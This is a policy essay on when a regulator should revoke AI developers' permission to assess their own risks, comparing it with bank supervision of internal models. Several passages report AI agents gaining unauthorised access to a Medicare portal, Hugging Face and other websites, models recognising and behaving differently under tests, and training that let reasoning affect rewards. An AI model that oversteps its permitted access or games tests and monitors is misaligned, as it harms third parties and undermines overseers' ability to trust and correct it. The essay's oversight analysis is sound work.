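When nobody can measure part of an argument, developers ask experts. A regulator might hope to identify reliable experts by scoring their forecasts of nearer-term events. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people, some of them specialists and some "superforecasters" with excellent track records, made forecasts about events from the next few years up to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of 172 questions.

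Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Over four questions on AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. Across all short-run questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

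Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so a regulator could not use the accuracy scores to choose among those estimates. The scores are more useful for narrower decisions. For example, an assessor who repeatedly underestimates how fast models improve should not decide how long a biological safety test will stay adequate. The median forecast was also considerably more accurate than individuals' forecasts, which is a reason to consult a panel, though a panel can share a bias, as this one did about AI.

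### What good tests can still miss

All these checks weaken once models reach the top of a test's scale. A regulator can deal with that by retiring the test, but the other problems are harder to spot.

Kaur points out that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it suspects a test, a thousand tests may provide little more evidence than one. OpenAI's simulation partly avoids this problem by using real conversations. Its models suspected a test about as rarely in the simulation as in ordinary use, and far less often than in traditional tests. But testers can't collect real conversations about most catastrophes, so they have to invent them, and models can more easily recognise invented conversations as tests.

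The safety margin for abilities that testers fail to bring out is also hard to set. One company, whose framework is quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements as grounds for a full new assessment and admits that their effect is very difficult to estimate. A developer might find that a model scores 40% on a dangerous task and allow for a rise to 50%. If an outsider's new tool then raises the score to 70%, the assessment fails, even if the original test was run perfectly.

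The most serious gap is a path to harm that nobody thought to test. During limited internal use, an OpenAI model built to work alone for long periods behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not captured, according to a company statement quoted by the blog thezvi. OpenAI stopped using the model internally, turned the failures into new tests, and found that improving on those tests made the model behave more safely in use. The Hugging Face break-in was similar in that outside evaluators had mostly tested models through the interface customers use, while the danger came from the company's internal systems. Developers can learn from failures like these because they survived them, but they may not survive the first failure of every kind.

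### What record would justify reliance

By the rule of three, a developer needs about 60 conclusions in a row that outsiders check and find correct to support a claim that fewer than 5% of its checkable conclusions are wrong. If one turns out to be wrong, the developer needs 93 checked conclusions in total.

A developer that reports three times a year on four risk domains reaches 12 main conclusions a year, so 60 would take five years. If each conclusion rests on five smaller claims, outsiders could check 60 in one year, but claims in the same group share staff and methods. Where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* the correlation within it, a standard correction is:

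*Effective number of claims = number checked ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

If the 60 claims fall into groups of five, with a correlation of 0.25 within each group, they count as 30 independent claims, and the developer needs two years. A permission could realistically last that long, although the models will have changed a great deal by then.

The regulator should choose which claims to check, and only after the developer has committed to its answers. Otherwise the developer could build its record from easy predictions. The record should include predictions about some models that were much more capable than their predecessors, because when a model has changed little, assuming no change is almost as accurate as predicting the change. Outside testers should also have shown that their methods can find a dangerous ability in a model known to have it.

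With such a record, a regulator could reasonably rely on the developer for the kinds of claim the record covers. For example, it might decide how many people may use a model based on the developer's own measurement of safeguard failures. To do that, it would need to set an acceptable failure rate. Aviation has a standard of one in a billion for its most serious failures, but no major jurisdiction has set a rate for high-risk AI, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026).

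No record of this kind could establish that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000 rather than one in 100. A developer knows which of its claims outsiders can check, so it could be scrupulous about those and optimistic about the rest. Even an honest developer could be right 60 times about models that can't help build a weapon and then misjudge the first one that can. The regulator would do better to set its own cautious assumptions for the parts of the estimate that nobody can test than to infer those parts from the developer's success elsewhere.

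## What should trigger revocation

A trading desk must switch to the formula after its thirteenth exception in 12 months, and nobody has to decide how serious that exception was. AI developers produce few such counts, so a regulator would mostly have to act on events, such as discovering that a filter was off or receiving an incident report weeks late. Possible triggers fall into five kinds.

| Trigger | Who would notice | How soon | How a developer could avoid it |
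|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | Outside testers, customers or victims, though often the developer first | Days for a test score, months for misuse, perhaps never for a rare catastrophe | Make vague predictions |
| Defective method | Reviewers who can see how the developer reached its conclusion | Weeks after they get access | Limit what reviewers see or publish |
| Breach of the developer's own commitments | Anyone, for a public deadline; staff and auditors, for an internal rule | The next day, or at the next audit | Promise little, or change the promise first |
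| Concealment or late reporting | Employees, journalists, victims or evaluators inside the company | Weeks to years | Avoid looking for incidents |
| Change that makes a method obsolete | The developer's own testers | When a new model's scores arrive | Keep using the old test, or choose new tasks that keep scores low |

### Ways round the triggers

The trigger would work better on claims that outsiders can test, such as a statement that a filter screens every conversation with people outside the company, because a vague prediction can hardly be wrong. For example, in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that these terms have strict definitions.

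Reviewers who see only a developer's account of its methods can spot a weak argument but probably not a badly run test. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

A regulator could reasonably stop relying on a developer's own checks for a fault that returns after the developer thought it had fixed it. For example, Anthropic accidentally let its models' written reasoning affect their rewards in several training runs. This makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring, because a model may learn to write whatever scores well. The fault affected 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and smaller shares for other recent models. Anthropic believed it had removed almost all instances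 of the fault, then found more.

Developers can also change a commitment before they break it. On May 5, 2026, Anthropic moved the target date for the first phase of an ambitious security research project from May 15 to September 30, because it thought another goal would do more for safety. That may have been the right decision, but a rule that revokes reliance when a developer misses a deadline would not have applied to it.

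Changing a danger threshold matters more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the old weapons threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges its models may give some attackers significant help but concludes they do not meet the new threshold. A permission tied to the old wording might therefore have ended.

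If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the blogger thezvi expects its developer to rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore it. But he also accepts that developers will never write strict rules if they can never relax them. A regulator could let developers tighten a commitment immediately but require its approval before they weaken one.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill on licensed verifiers, a developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. A developer that left its agents' logs unread might never learn enough for the 72 hours to begin, so the regulator would also need to set a deadline for reading the logs.

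AI could help search for omissions in developers' risk assessments. Anthropic gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages and documents and asked it to check the draft risk report. In 24 minutes, the model wrote a review that found the misalignment section candid overall but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also objected to the complete redaction of an informative incident. A regulator should not rely solely on a developer's own model to assess that developer, but it could run a similar search with a model of its choice.

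When methods become obsolete, the problem is which tasks the tests contain. rud.is notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research are saturated. Anthropic also asks models to diagnose problems it has already solved, excluding those Mythos Preview solves reliably. An unreleased model called Model 2 scores 62.8% on this test. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff.

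Leaving out easy problems keeps a test informative but lowers the scores. Suppose a model solves 163 of 200 problems, or about 82%. If the developer drops 100 of the solved problems, the score falls to 63%. A regulator should therefore approve the problems and the pass mark together.

### The grounds for revoking a verifier's licence

The FRONTIER Act has something close to a draft list of triggers, though for verifiers rather than developers. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the government made any of six findings, and its regulations could add others.

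| Finding about a verifier | Possible equivalent for a developer |
|---|---|
| Its plan is materially misleading or inaccurate | Its application misdescribes how it assesses risk |
| It departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work | It skips or alters an approved test |
| A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry | Managers responsible for sales take control of the safety team |
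| Models it verified lack acceptable protection against catastrophe | A model it judged safe turns out to lack that protection |
| Technology has made its methods obsolete | An approved test can no longer measure its newest models |
| It fails to meet its other duties under the verification section | It reports late or obstructs a reviewer |

The rule on failed models is strict because it applies even if the verifier was careful and no one was hurt. Under the bill's definition, a model fails if its catastrophic risk outweighs its expected benefits. To apply this rule to a developer, a regulator would have to estimate both itself, which is much of the work it had hoped to leave to the developer. A measurable version would be easier to use. For example, the regulator could revoke permission if outsiders got past a safeguard at more than three times the rate the developer had claimed.

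A verifier can keep its licence after a failure if it shows that it reported the weakness and recommended adequate corrections. It must also show that the model failed because the developer did not make those corrections, and that the verifier's own work was not at fault.

A developer could not use this defence in the same form, because it can act on its own warning. If the company went ahead despite a danger its staff knew about, its failure is worse. A fair equivalent would protect a developer that had told the regulator about a weakness and taken suitable precautions, or one whose customer had ignored its instructions and disabled a safeguard.

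The defence also rewards long lists of warnings, because a verifier that names 200 possible weaknesses in every report has probably mentioned whichever one later matters. The bill limits this by also requiring adequate corrections. A regulator would want the same condition for developers, because their reports can also be long (Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages).

The rule on obsolete methods would be the easiest to apply to developers because it doesn't imply misconduct. It should end only the permission to use the outdated method.

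### Anthropic's eleven-month gap

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not screen conversations on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. The same fault stopped the system from recording these conversations for review.

Anthropic's February risk report did not consider these platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its rating for that period from "very low" to "low". The defective-method trigger would have fired, because the assessment left out a route to the models. The wrong-prediction trigger would also have fired if Anthropic had told the regulator that its filters covered all outside users. But neither could have fired until Anthropic found the gap, because outsiders had no practical way to see it.

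Anthropic then had an AI model search every message people sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from exercises in which people attacked the models, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is fairly reassuring, but 30 is a small sample. If 35 of the 378 conversations had involved real misuse, a sample of 30 would have included none of them about 5% of the time. Anthropic also concluded that other similar problems were now more likely to exist.

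A regulator should respond by withdrawing Anthropic's permission to rely on its own checks that its biological and chemical safeguards are working. Outsiders would then inspect every way people can reach the models. The inspection should include the platforms' security, because a few contractors separately gained unauthorised access to several models there, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach without its blocking biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic could keep its permissions to measure what models can do in biology and for automated research, because the gap is not evidence against either.

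The late-reporting trigger is harder to apply. Anthropic published its account on August 14, about four months after the gap ended. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophe, loss of control, and certain kinds of deception by a model. It would probably not cover a broken filter with no known victim. A self-assessment permission would therefore need its own rule requiring developers to promptly report the failure of any safeguard their assessments depend on.

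### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

If automating AI research doubles the pace of AI progress, Anthropic treats that as an early warning of much faster progress. In its public August report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic expressed more doubt in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it said the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two.

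METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the public report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the early-warning threshold. It calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

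The figure of 1.97 is too uncertain to support a wrong-prediction trigger. Most of METR's team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, so AI alone would account for a pace about 1.8 times the old one, still below the threshold.

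Whether the concealment trigger should fire depends on what the regulator had received. Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate but left out a doubt that readers needed to know about. If the regulator had the private version, Anthropic concealed nothing from it, and a correction to the public report might be enough. METR's work on the February report provides a precedent. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public text. If the regulator had seen only the public version, the omission would be much more serious.

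The clearest trigger here is obsolescence, because Anthropic no longer had a method that could reliably show which side of its threshold it was on. The regulator should revoke only Anthropic's right to declare itself below the threshold, and only for automated research. Anthropic would then have to take the precautions meant for models above the threshold until outsiders agreed that they were unnecessary.

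METR published its findings almost twelve weeks after the August report, and Anthropic could have used new models internally throughout that time. The public also can't fully check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. A regulator that relied on such a review would need to see the redacted evidence.

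### OpenAI's agents

In June 2026, an OpenAI research team was using an agent to study public spending on medicines when the agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Investigators have found no evidence that it reached personal information (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The prime minister alleges that the agent also wrote files to an internal server, but OpenAI's published account does not confirm this (Novaknown, 2026, *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later*).

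OpenAI says it learned of the breach in August. It emailed a general government mailbox on September 10, and the report reached Australia's cyber security agency five days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays within the government.

OpenAI would have met the late-reporting trigger under a 72-hour limit, because it sent its email at least ten days after discovering the breach. But most of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach, so the larger failure was its monitoring, which counts as a defective method. The FRONTIER Act might not have helped Australia much, because it is unclear whether this breach would count as a loss of control under the bill, and the 72-hour report would go to an American official rather than the victim.

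OpenAI should lose permission to decide for itself which agents can work on the open internet without outside monitoring. It could keep permission to assess biological risk itself, since the breach isn't evidence that its biological assessments are wrong.

The break-in at Hugging Face is a worse case because OpenAI's staff had warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's own technical report. About a month before the main alert, an internal team had seen agents use the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, and the break-in followed in July.

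A trigger based on wrong predictions would revoke reliance only after the break-in. The regulator would do better to require developers to stop a test whenever agents leave their permitted environment, so that continuing would itself be a breach. If OpenAI continued such a test, it would lose permission to run them on its own judgement in both the cyberattack and loss-of-control domains.

In another case, OpenAI confirmed only after a Reuters report that its agents had targeted a wiki. Fortune (2026) reports claims by unnamed employees that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. If a regulator established that executives had hidden the incident, it should withdraw every permission the company held, because each one depends on the company reporting what it knows. But it should not do so based on a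 disputed press report.

OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. That defence is reasonable while no clear rule exists, but a permission could remove it by specifying what a developer must report and when.

### Automatic triggers and judgement

Automatic triggers work best for events that are hard to dispute, such as a missed reporting deadline, an expired test or a refusal to let a reviewer in. The developer knows the consequence in advance, and the regulator does not have to justify each decision to a powerful company. The automatic consequence should still be small, because a missed deadline can mean a report that is an hour late or one that is a month late.

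The regulator should judge case by case whether a wrong prediction or a defective method warrants revocation, because the right response depends on the cause. An automatic trigger set at a doubling of research speed would revoke reliance at an estimate of 2.03 but not at 1.97, although nobody can measure the difference. It would also encourage the developer to dispute small differences in the estimate.

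The FRONTIER Act combines official judgment with mandatory revocation. For example, an official decides whether a verifier's methods are obsolete, but must revoke the licence after finding that they are. This prevents the official from recognising a failure and doing nothing, though it may also tempt an official who doesn't want to revoke the licence to avoid making the finding.

A regulator of AI developers could reduce that temptation by making the review automatic but using its own judgement about the outcome. For example, if an outside reviewer formally disagreed with a developer's conclusion, the regulator would have 30 days to publish a decision on whether to change the permission. It could still choose a lesser penalty, but it would have to explain why.

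### Errors that developers report themselves

Almost everything outsiders know about the eleven-month gap comes from Anthropic. If the company had expected to lose a permission for disclosing the fault, it might have fixed it and said nothing. thezvi's opinion of Anthropic improved moderately, largely because the report revealed failures that the company did not have to disclose.

Disclosure also helps other developers find their own mistakes. According to thezvi, one of Anthropic's tests gave its models unintended internet access 141,006 times and led to three break-ins at real websites. Anthropic noticed this only during a large review prompted by the events at OpenAI. If the threat of a penalty had kept OpenAI quiet, Anthropic might have taken longer to look.

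A regulator can reduce this problem by treating self-reported errors more leniently. If a developer considers only its own costs, it will report an error when:

*cost of reporting < chance that someone else finds the error × cost of being caught hiding it*

Suppose a developer that reports an error must pay $2 million for outsiders to repeat its tests, while one caught hiding an error loses a permission worth $20 million. If outsiders discover one hidden error in 20, hiding an error costs $1 million on average, which is less than reporting it. If they discover one in five, hiding costs $4 million on average, and reporting is cheaper. Leniency therefore encourages developers to report errors only if inspectors, employees or journalists find enough hidden ones.

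The FRONTIER Act has a good-faith exemption like those in the state laws, but it gives a developer no extra credit for finding and reporting its own mistakes.

Leniency also must not weaken public protection. A broken biological filter is equally dangerous whether the developer or someone else finds the fault, so the regulator should require outside checks of the safeguard in either case. It can be lenient about fines, how long the checks last, and whether the developer loses permissions in other domains.

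A developer should earn this treatment only if it reports a problem before learning that an outsider has found it. OpenAI's confirmation of the wiki incident would not qualify. Anthropic would deserve credit for containing contractors' unauthorised access to its models within 90 minutes, but not for discovering it, because it learned of the access from an outside tip. A developer also should not get full credit each time it reports the same fault. Anthropic, for example, found that it had again trained models on transcripts it meant to exclude, after its filters had failed unnoticed for several model generations.

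Regulators should not revoke reliance merely because a developer raises its own risk estimate. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" because it was less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". If raising the rating had meant losing a permission, the company would have had a strong reason to keep the lower rating.

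## Whether supervisors withdraw permission in practice

When bank supervisors find a bad model, they usually order repairs and make the bank hold more capital in the meantime. The European Central Bank's records are the best evidence of this, because it has inspected nearly every large euro-area bank that uses internal models. The records don't show whether supervisors rarely revoke permission because they rarely need to or because they are reluctant to.

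### The ECB's review of internal models

Between 2016 and 2021, the ECB and national supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. They examined almost all of the banks' models of trading losses, but only the most important models of loan losses. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports more than 5,800 faults. Inspectors graded them from F1 (low impact) to F4 (very high), and about 30% were F3 or F4.

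One common error made borrowers look safer than they were. A bank should calculate its default rate for each year and then average those rates. Several banks instead divided their total defaults over all years by their total borrowers, which gives more weight to the years with the most borrowers. In the ECB's example, a bank grows from 500 to 2,400 borrowers over seven years while its yearly default rate falls from 5% to 2.3%. The correct average is 3.1%, but the banks' method gives 2.7%.

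Not every finding showed carelessness. National supervisors had interpreted some rules differently before the ECB took over, and other rules had been unclear.

The review led to 253 decisions, some of which the ECB was still issuing when it published the report. About 74% contained at least one limitation, a temporary restriction on how the bank could use its model. The ECB might exclude some loans from the model, raise the model's estimates or set a minimum for them. It also ordered banks to fix problems, giving them less than a year for a quarter of the orders and more than 18 months for about a third. If a bank disregards a limitation or misses a deadline, the ECB can revoke its permission.

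The ECB estimated that the limitations, together with model changes it approved during the review, would raise the banks' risk-weighted assets by €275 billion, or 12% of the amount the inspected models covered. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets after scaling each one by its estimated risk. At the basic capital requirement of 8% of risk-weighted assets, the banks would need €22 billion more capital. The median increase per investigation was 10% but the average was 26%, so a few banks' models must have been far too optimistic.

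For trading models, the ECB set the capital multiplier for value-at-risk at an average of 0.63 (21%) above the minimum of 3 across 30 banks. Only about half of the banks received a higher multiplier than before, because many already had a surcharge.

The ECB concluded that banks could continue using internal models. Its summary of the decisions doesn't say how many permissions it revoked, if any. In a few cases, it had general doubts about a bank's estimates of both how often borrowers would default and how much the bank would then lose. It let the bank keep the model but set a floor on its capital requirement, equal to the amount given by the standardised approach's formula. While the floor lasted, the bank needed at least as much capital as if it had lost permission, and more if its model gave a higher figure.

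The ECB still considered this milder than revocation, because the bank could either repair the model or apply to give it up. Some banks asked to return to simpler approaches. A count of formal revocations would therefore miss many cases in which a bank stopped benefiting from its model.

### Which faults cost banks the most

In *Severity over quantity. Drivers of supervisory capital add-ons in internal ratings-based models*, Beyer and Kund identified 267 inspections of loan models that ended in a limitation between 2014 and 2020. They followed 50 banks for 24 quarters and compared the risk-weighted assets that limitations added, as a share of each bank's total assets, with the number of findings at each severity level.

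Only the number of F4 findings reliably predicted the size of the increase. Minor findings made no clear difference, however many there were, even at banks that also had serious ones.

The serious findings were concentrated in breaches of the data rules, which cover how a bank collects, checks and manages the records its models use. Those breaches were also associated with larger capital increases, though this link disappeared in one of the statistical checks. The result for F4 findings held in every check, but a link between severe findings and large capital increases is to be expected, because inspectors grade a finding partly by its effect on required capital.

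Beyer and Kund also compare limitations with fines. Limitations required banks to hold at least €10 billion of extra capital, while all the ECB's sanctions up to the end of 2020 came to €44.3 million. The two amounts aren't directly comparable, because a bank keeps its capital but loses the money it pays in fines. But if capital costs a bank five percentage points a year more than borrowing, holding €10 billion of it costs an extra €500 million a year, more than eleven times the sanctions total.

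Repairs were slow. Inspectors raised new findings faster than banks closed old ones, so unresolved faults accumulated.

### How JPMorgan halved its reported risk

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. Its traders in London held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. In December 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes an internal plan to cut them by $13 billion, more than half of it by changing the models.

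In mid-January 2012, new trades pushed the office over its value-at-risk limit of $95 million and the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Chief executive Jamie Dimon and the chief risk officer approved a temporary bank-wide limit of $140 million until a new model was ready. The new model took effect on January 27 and put the office's value-at-risk at $66 million, compared with $132 million under the old model for the same day.

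The man who designed the model also ran it, entering data into spreadsheets by hand. The spreadsheets contained errors that lowered the result. The bank's reviewers had noticed some of the operational problems and asked for repairs, but they approved the model without waiting for the repairs. Normally the bank would have run the old and new models side by side for several months.

The bank also left the office's limit at $95 million, although someone had recommended cutting it to $70 million to match the new model. With this extra room, the traders kept buying, and the face value of the portfolio, after offsetting opposite positions, grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March 2012. By December, the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion.

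Backtesting might not have exposed the model's flaws quickly, because the traders were also understating their losses. By March 16 they had reported a loss of $161 million for the year. The loss would have been $593 million if they had valued their positions at the midpoint of market prices, as the office had usually done before.

In late February, another of the bank's models had calculated that the office could lose $6.3 billion in a year, a figure that one of the office's risk managers called "garbage". In a letter to regulators, the chairman of the Senate subcommittee cited this as proof that some risk models predict losses accurately (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2013)). This slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because $6.3 billion was its worst case for a year of severe market stress and the markets in 2012 were fairly calm. But the figure should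 have made the bank investigate. The chairman urged regulators to limit banks' discretion over their models and promote standardised ones.

JPMorgan's main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), should have had to approve the new value-at-risk model, but the bank didn't obtain its approval. The OCC could still have intervened, because the bank had notified it that the model was expected to cut the investment office's value-at-risk by 44%, but the OCC asked no questions. After newspapers reported the trades in April, the bank reassured the OCC, which considered the matter closed by the end of the month.

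On May 10 the bank itself withdrew the new model and restored the old one. It raised its published first-quarter value-at-risk for the office from $67 million to $129 million. The OCC began an intensive inquiry only after this. It sent the bank six letters of criticism in 2012. In one, it wrote that several value-at-risk models lacked proper internal review and others lacked the required regulatory approval. In January 2013 it ordered the bank to correct its practices.

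The OCC fined JPMorgan $300 million in September 2013 (OCC, 2013). Two other American regulators and one British regulator also fined the bank, bringing the total to $920 million, according to American Banker's *Regulators Hit JPMorgan with $920M in 'Whale' Fines*.

### Fines for breaking the terms of a permission

In March 2026, the ECB (2026) fined BofA Securities Europe, part of Bank of America, €6.2 million for using its trading model outside the permitted scope. From 2022 to 2024, the bank included options on government bonds in the model although it knew its permission didn't cover them. It under-reported its risk-weighted assets for six consecutive reporting periods. The ECB classed the breach as "severe", the middle of its five grades, but announced no restriction on the bank's permission in its notice.

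The ECB fined the German bank Helaba €6.825 million. For three quarters of 2020, Helaba chose to disregard increased volatility when it used its trading models, and so reported too little risk (Debrecen Sun's *ECB sanctions Landesbank Hessen-Thüringen Girozentrale for misreporting capital needs*).

Other banks were slow to adopt better models. Belfius, in Belgium, asked in 2021 to replace outdated models, and the ECB agreed on condition that the bank did so by January 2024. Belfius missed the deadline and paid a €6.94 million fine, according to Finadium's *ECB fines Belgian bank €6.9mn for internal models breach*. Banque Internationale à Luxembourg kept using an old approach to loans already in default for a year after it should have switched to newly approved models. It overstated its capital for three quarters in a row and was fined €3.255 million, according to the ECB's *Imposition of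 an administrative penalty on Banque Internationale à Luxembourg S.A* (2026).

These cases show that after granting a permission, a supervisor has to keep track of what the bank is putting through the model and whether the bank has replaced a model the supervisor no longer accepts.

### Change first, investigation later

Until recently, a bank that wanted to make a material change to a loan model had to wait for the ECB's approval, often while maintaining both the old and new versions. A reform the ECB set for October 1, 2026 lets the bank use the new version before any investigation, provided its own control staff credibly confirm that the model follows the rules. In sensitive cases, the ECB can still insist on investigating first.

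The floor described earlier limits the immediate danger. Suppose the old model requires €100 million of capital, the new one requires €80 million, and an accurate model would require €120 million. The floor is 98% of the old risk weights, so the bank holds €98 million until the ECB investigates. That is €22 million less than it needs, but it would have been €20 million short if it had kept the old model while waiting for approval.

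A similar floor would have kept JPMorgan's plan from working. The office's value-at-risk would have fallen only from $132 million to about $129 million, still well above its limit.

The reform relies more on each bank's control staff, and at JPMorgan the equivalent staff approved a model they knew had problems. In the ECB's review, weaknesses in this kind of internal checking were among the most common findings in several areas. The ECB says banks' checks have improved substantially since then. If the ECB is wrong, it will more often have to withdraw permission for a model that a bank is already using, which is harder than refusing an application. The ECB could also leave the floor in place, and then the bank would have little to gain from a model that understates its risk.

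New European standards also reduce the number of changes that count as material. Banks need only notify the ECB of the rest, and JPMorgan's notices show that a supervisor can receive a warning and fail to act on it.

### Why full revocation is rare

The ECB's review offers some evidence that measures short of revocation work. Banks had to hold more capital while they repaired their models, and some gave up models voluntarily. Where the ECB set a capital floor at the level of the standardised approach, revocation would not have required any more capital. The ECB also eased some surcharges by lowering the multipliers for trading models at some banks.

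The review also found that banks' estimates of their losses on defaulted loans to large companies and financial institutions became much more alike. This is weaker evidence, because the ECB had imposed the same floor on many of those banks' estimates, which would have made them converge even if no model had improved.

Supervisors also seem to avoid revoking permission. The ECB left permissions in place even where it doubted all of a loan model's main estimates. A limitation usually lasts until the ECB confirms that the bank has completed the linked repairs, so neither side has to decide whether the model is worth saving. The growing backlog of findings suggests that this process can take a long time. Any such reluctance would not be new, since the Basel Committee admitted that supervisors lacked a credible way to remove permission before its trading-desk reform.

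JPMorgan's case suggests a third explanation, that supervisors often don't know enough to consider revocation. The OCC never had to decide whether to withdraw permission for the flawed model, because it didn't look at the model until the bank had abandoned it.

In the worst cases, the ECB's measures seem to have protected banks' capital about as well as revocation would have. There is much less evidence that the measures led banks to repair bad models.

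Repeat inspections would be the best way to tell whether lesser measures work. Suppose the ECB reinspected 100 models two years after giving each an F4 finding. If 85 now passed and banks had stopped using most of the other 15, lesser measures would be working. If only 40 passed and most of the other 60 had received another extension, the ECB would probably be avoiding revocation.

Researchers could also compare banks of different sizes. If small banks lost permission for faults that led only to higher capital requirements for large banks, supervisors would seem to fear the consequences of revocation. Internal files would be more direct evidence, because they would show how often inspectors recommended revocation and senior officials chose something milder. The ECB could publish those numbers without naming any bank.

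### What changes with only a few firms

If an AI regulator supervised five frontier developers, each with permission in four risk domains, it would have 20 permissions to check, compared with the 200 investigations in the ECB's review. It could probably inspect each one every year, so it would have less excuse for missing problems.

Deciding what to do about a bad assessment would be harder. The ECB could compare 30 banks when it set multipliers for trading models and show each bank that it was treating the others the same way. With five developers, each serious case would be nearly unique. A developer could argue that the regulator was singling it out, and a government that used the developer's models might be tempted to agree.

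The regulator would also have too few cases to judge statistically whether its milder measures worked. Even two serious faults a year would give it only 20 cases after a decade. So it would need to publish what happened in each case, including the restriction it imposed, the deadline for repairs and whether the developer met it.

A restriction should also have an end date. If the regulator limited a developer's biological permission for six months, the permission could then lapse unless outsiders had confirmed the repair. The regulator would have to act to preserve a doubtful permission, whereas under the ECB's system a limitation can continue until someone acts to end it. If the outsiders were late through no fault of the developer, the regulator could grant one extension and publish its reasons.

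An AI regulator could safely give a developer 18 months to fix an assessment only after imposing precautions as protective as a bank's extra capital. Otherwise it should suspend the permission first and let the developer fix the assessment under the default obligations.

The regulator could also require a developer to use its old and new methods side by side for a while, as JPMorgan should have done. If a new biological test halved the estimated risk, officials would have to explain the difference before accepting the lower figure. They should also check the underlying records early, because many of the banks' serious faults involved data. For an AI developer, those records would include a list of everyone with access to its models and logs showing which conversations its filters had screened. Such a check might have found the gap in Anthropic's biological filters well before eleven months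 had passed.

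## What applies after permission is lost, and the minimum that always applies

When a bank supervisor withdraws permission for a bank's model, it can fall back on a replacement figure the bank has already calculated. An AI regulator would have to create a fallback first. It would also have to decide which precautions a developer must take even when the developer's own assessment is reassuring.

### Why a bank can switch to the formula at once

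Under the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, banks that use models still report the formula's figure to their supervisor every month and whenever the supervisor asks. The formula can't measure every risk, so it includes an extra charge for certain unusual holdings.

Under Britain's desk-level rules, a bank must act immediately if a desk no longer qualifies. It must tell the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), stop using the model for that desk, and apply the formula from the next reporting date. The switch doesn't require an official decision, though the PRA can let a desk keep its model in exceptional circumstances.

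American regulators proposed in March 2026 to make the formula the default for trading risk. A bank could use models only with approval for each trading desk, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). Under the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, a country can refuse to allow internal models and still comply with the international standard. The formula therefore has to be good enough to serve as the whole system. Similarly, a useful test for an AI fallback is whether a regulator would be willing to apply it to every developer for years.

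### Four possible fallbacks for AI

No AI regulator has a formula, but it could prepare four kinds of default obligation.

| Fallback | Main cost | How soon it takes effect | Models on the developer's own computers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment by an outside body | Assessors' time, and delay while they work | Weeks, or months if there is a queue | Stay in use during the assessment unless the regulator also restricts them | Outsiders can find out how dangerous they are, but not recall them |
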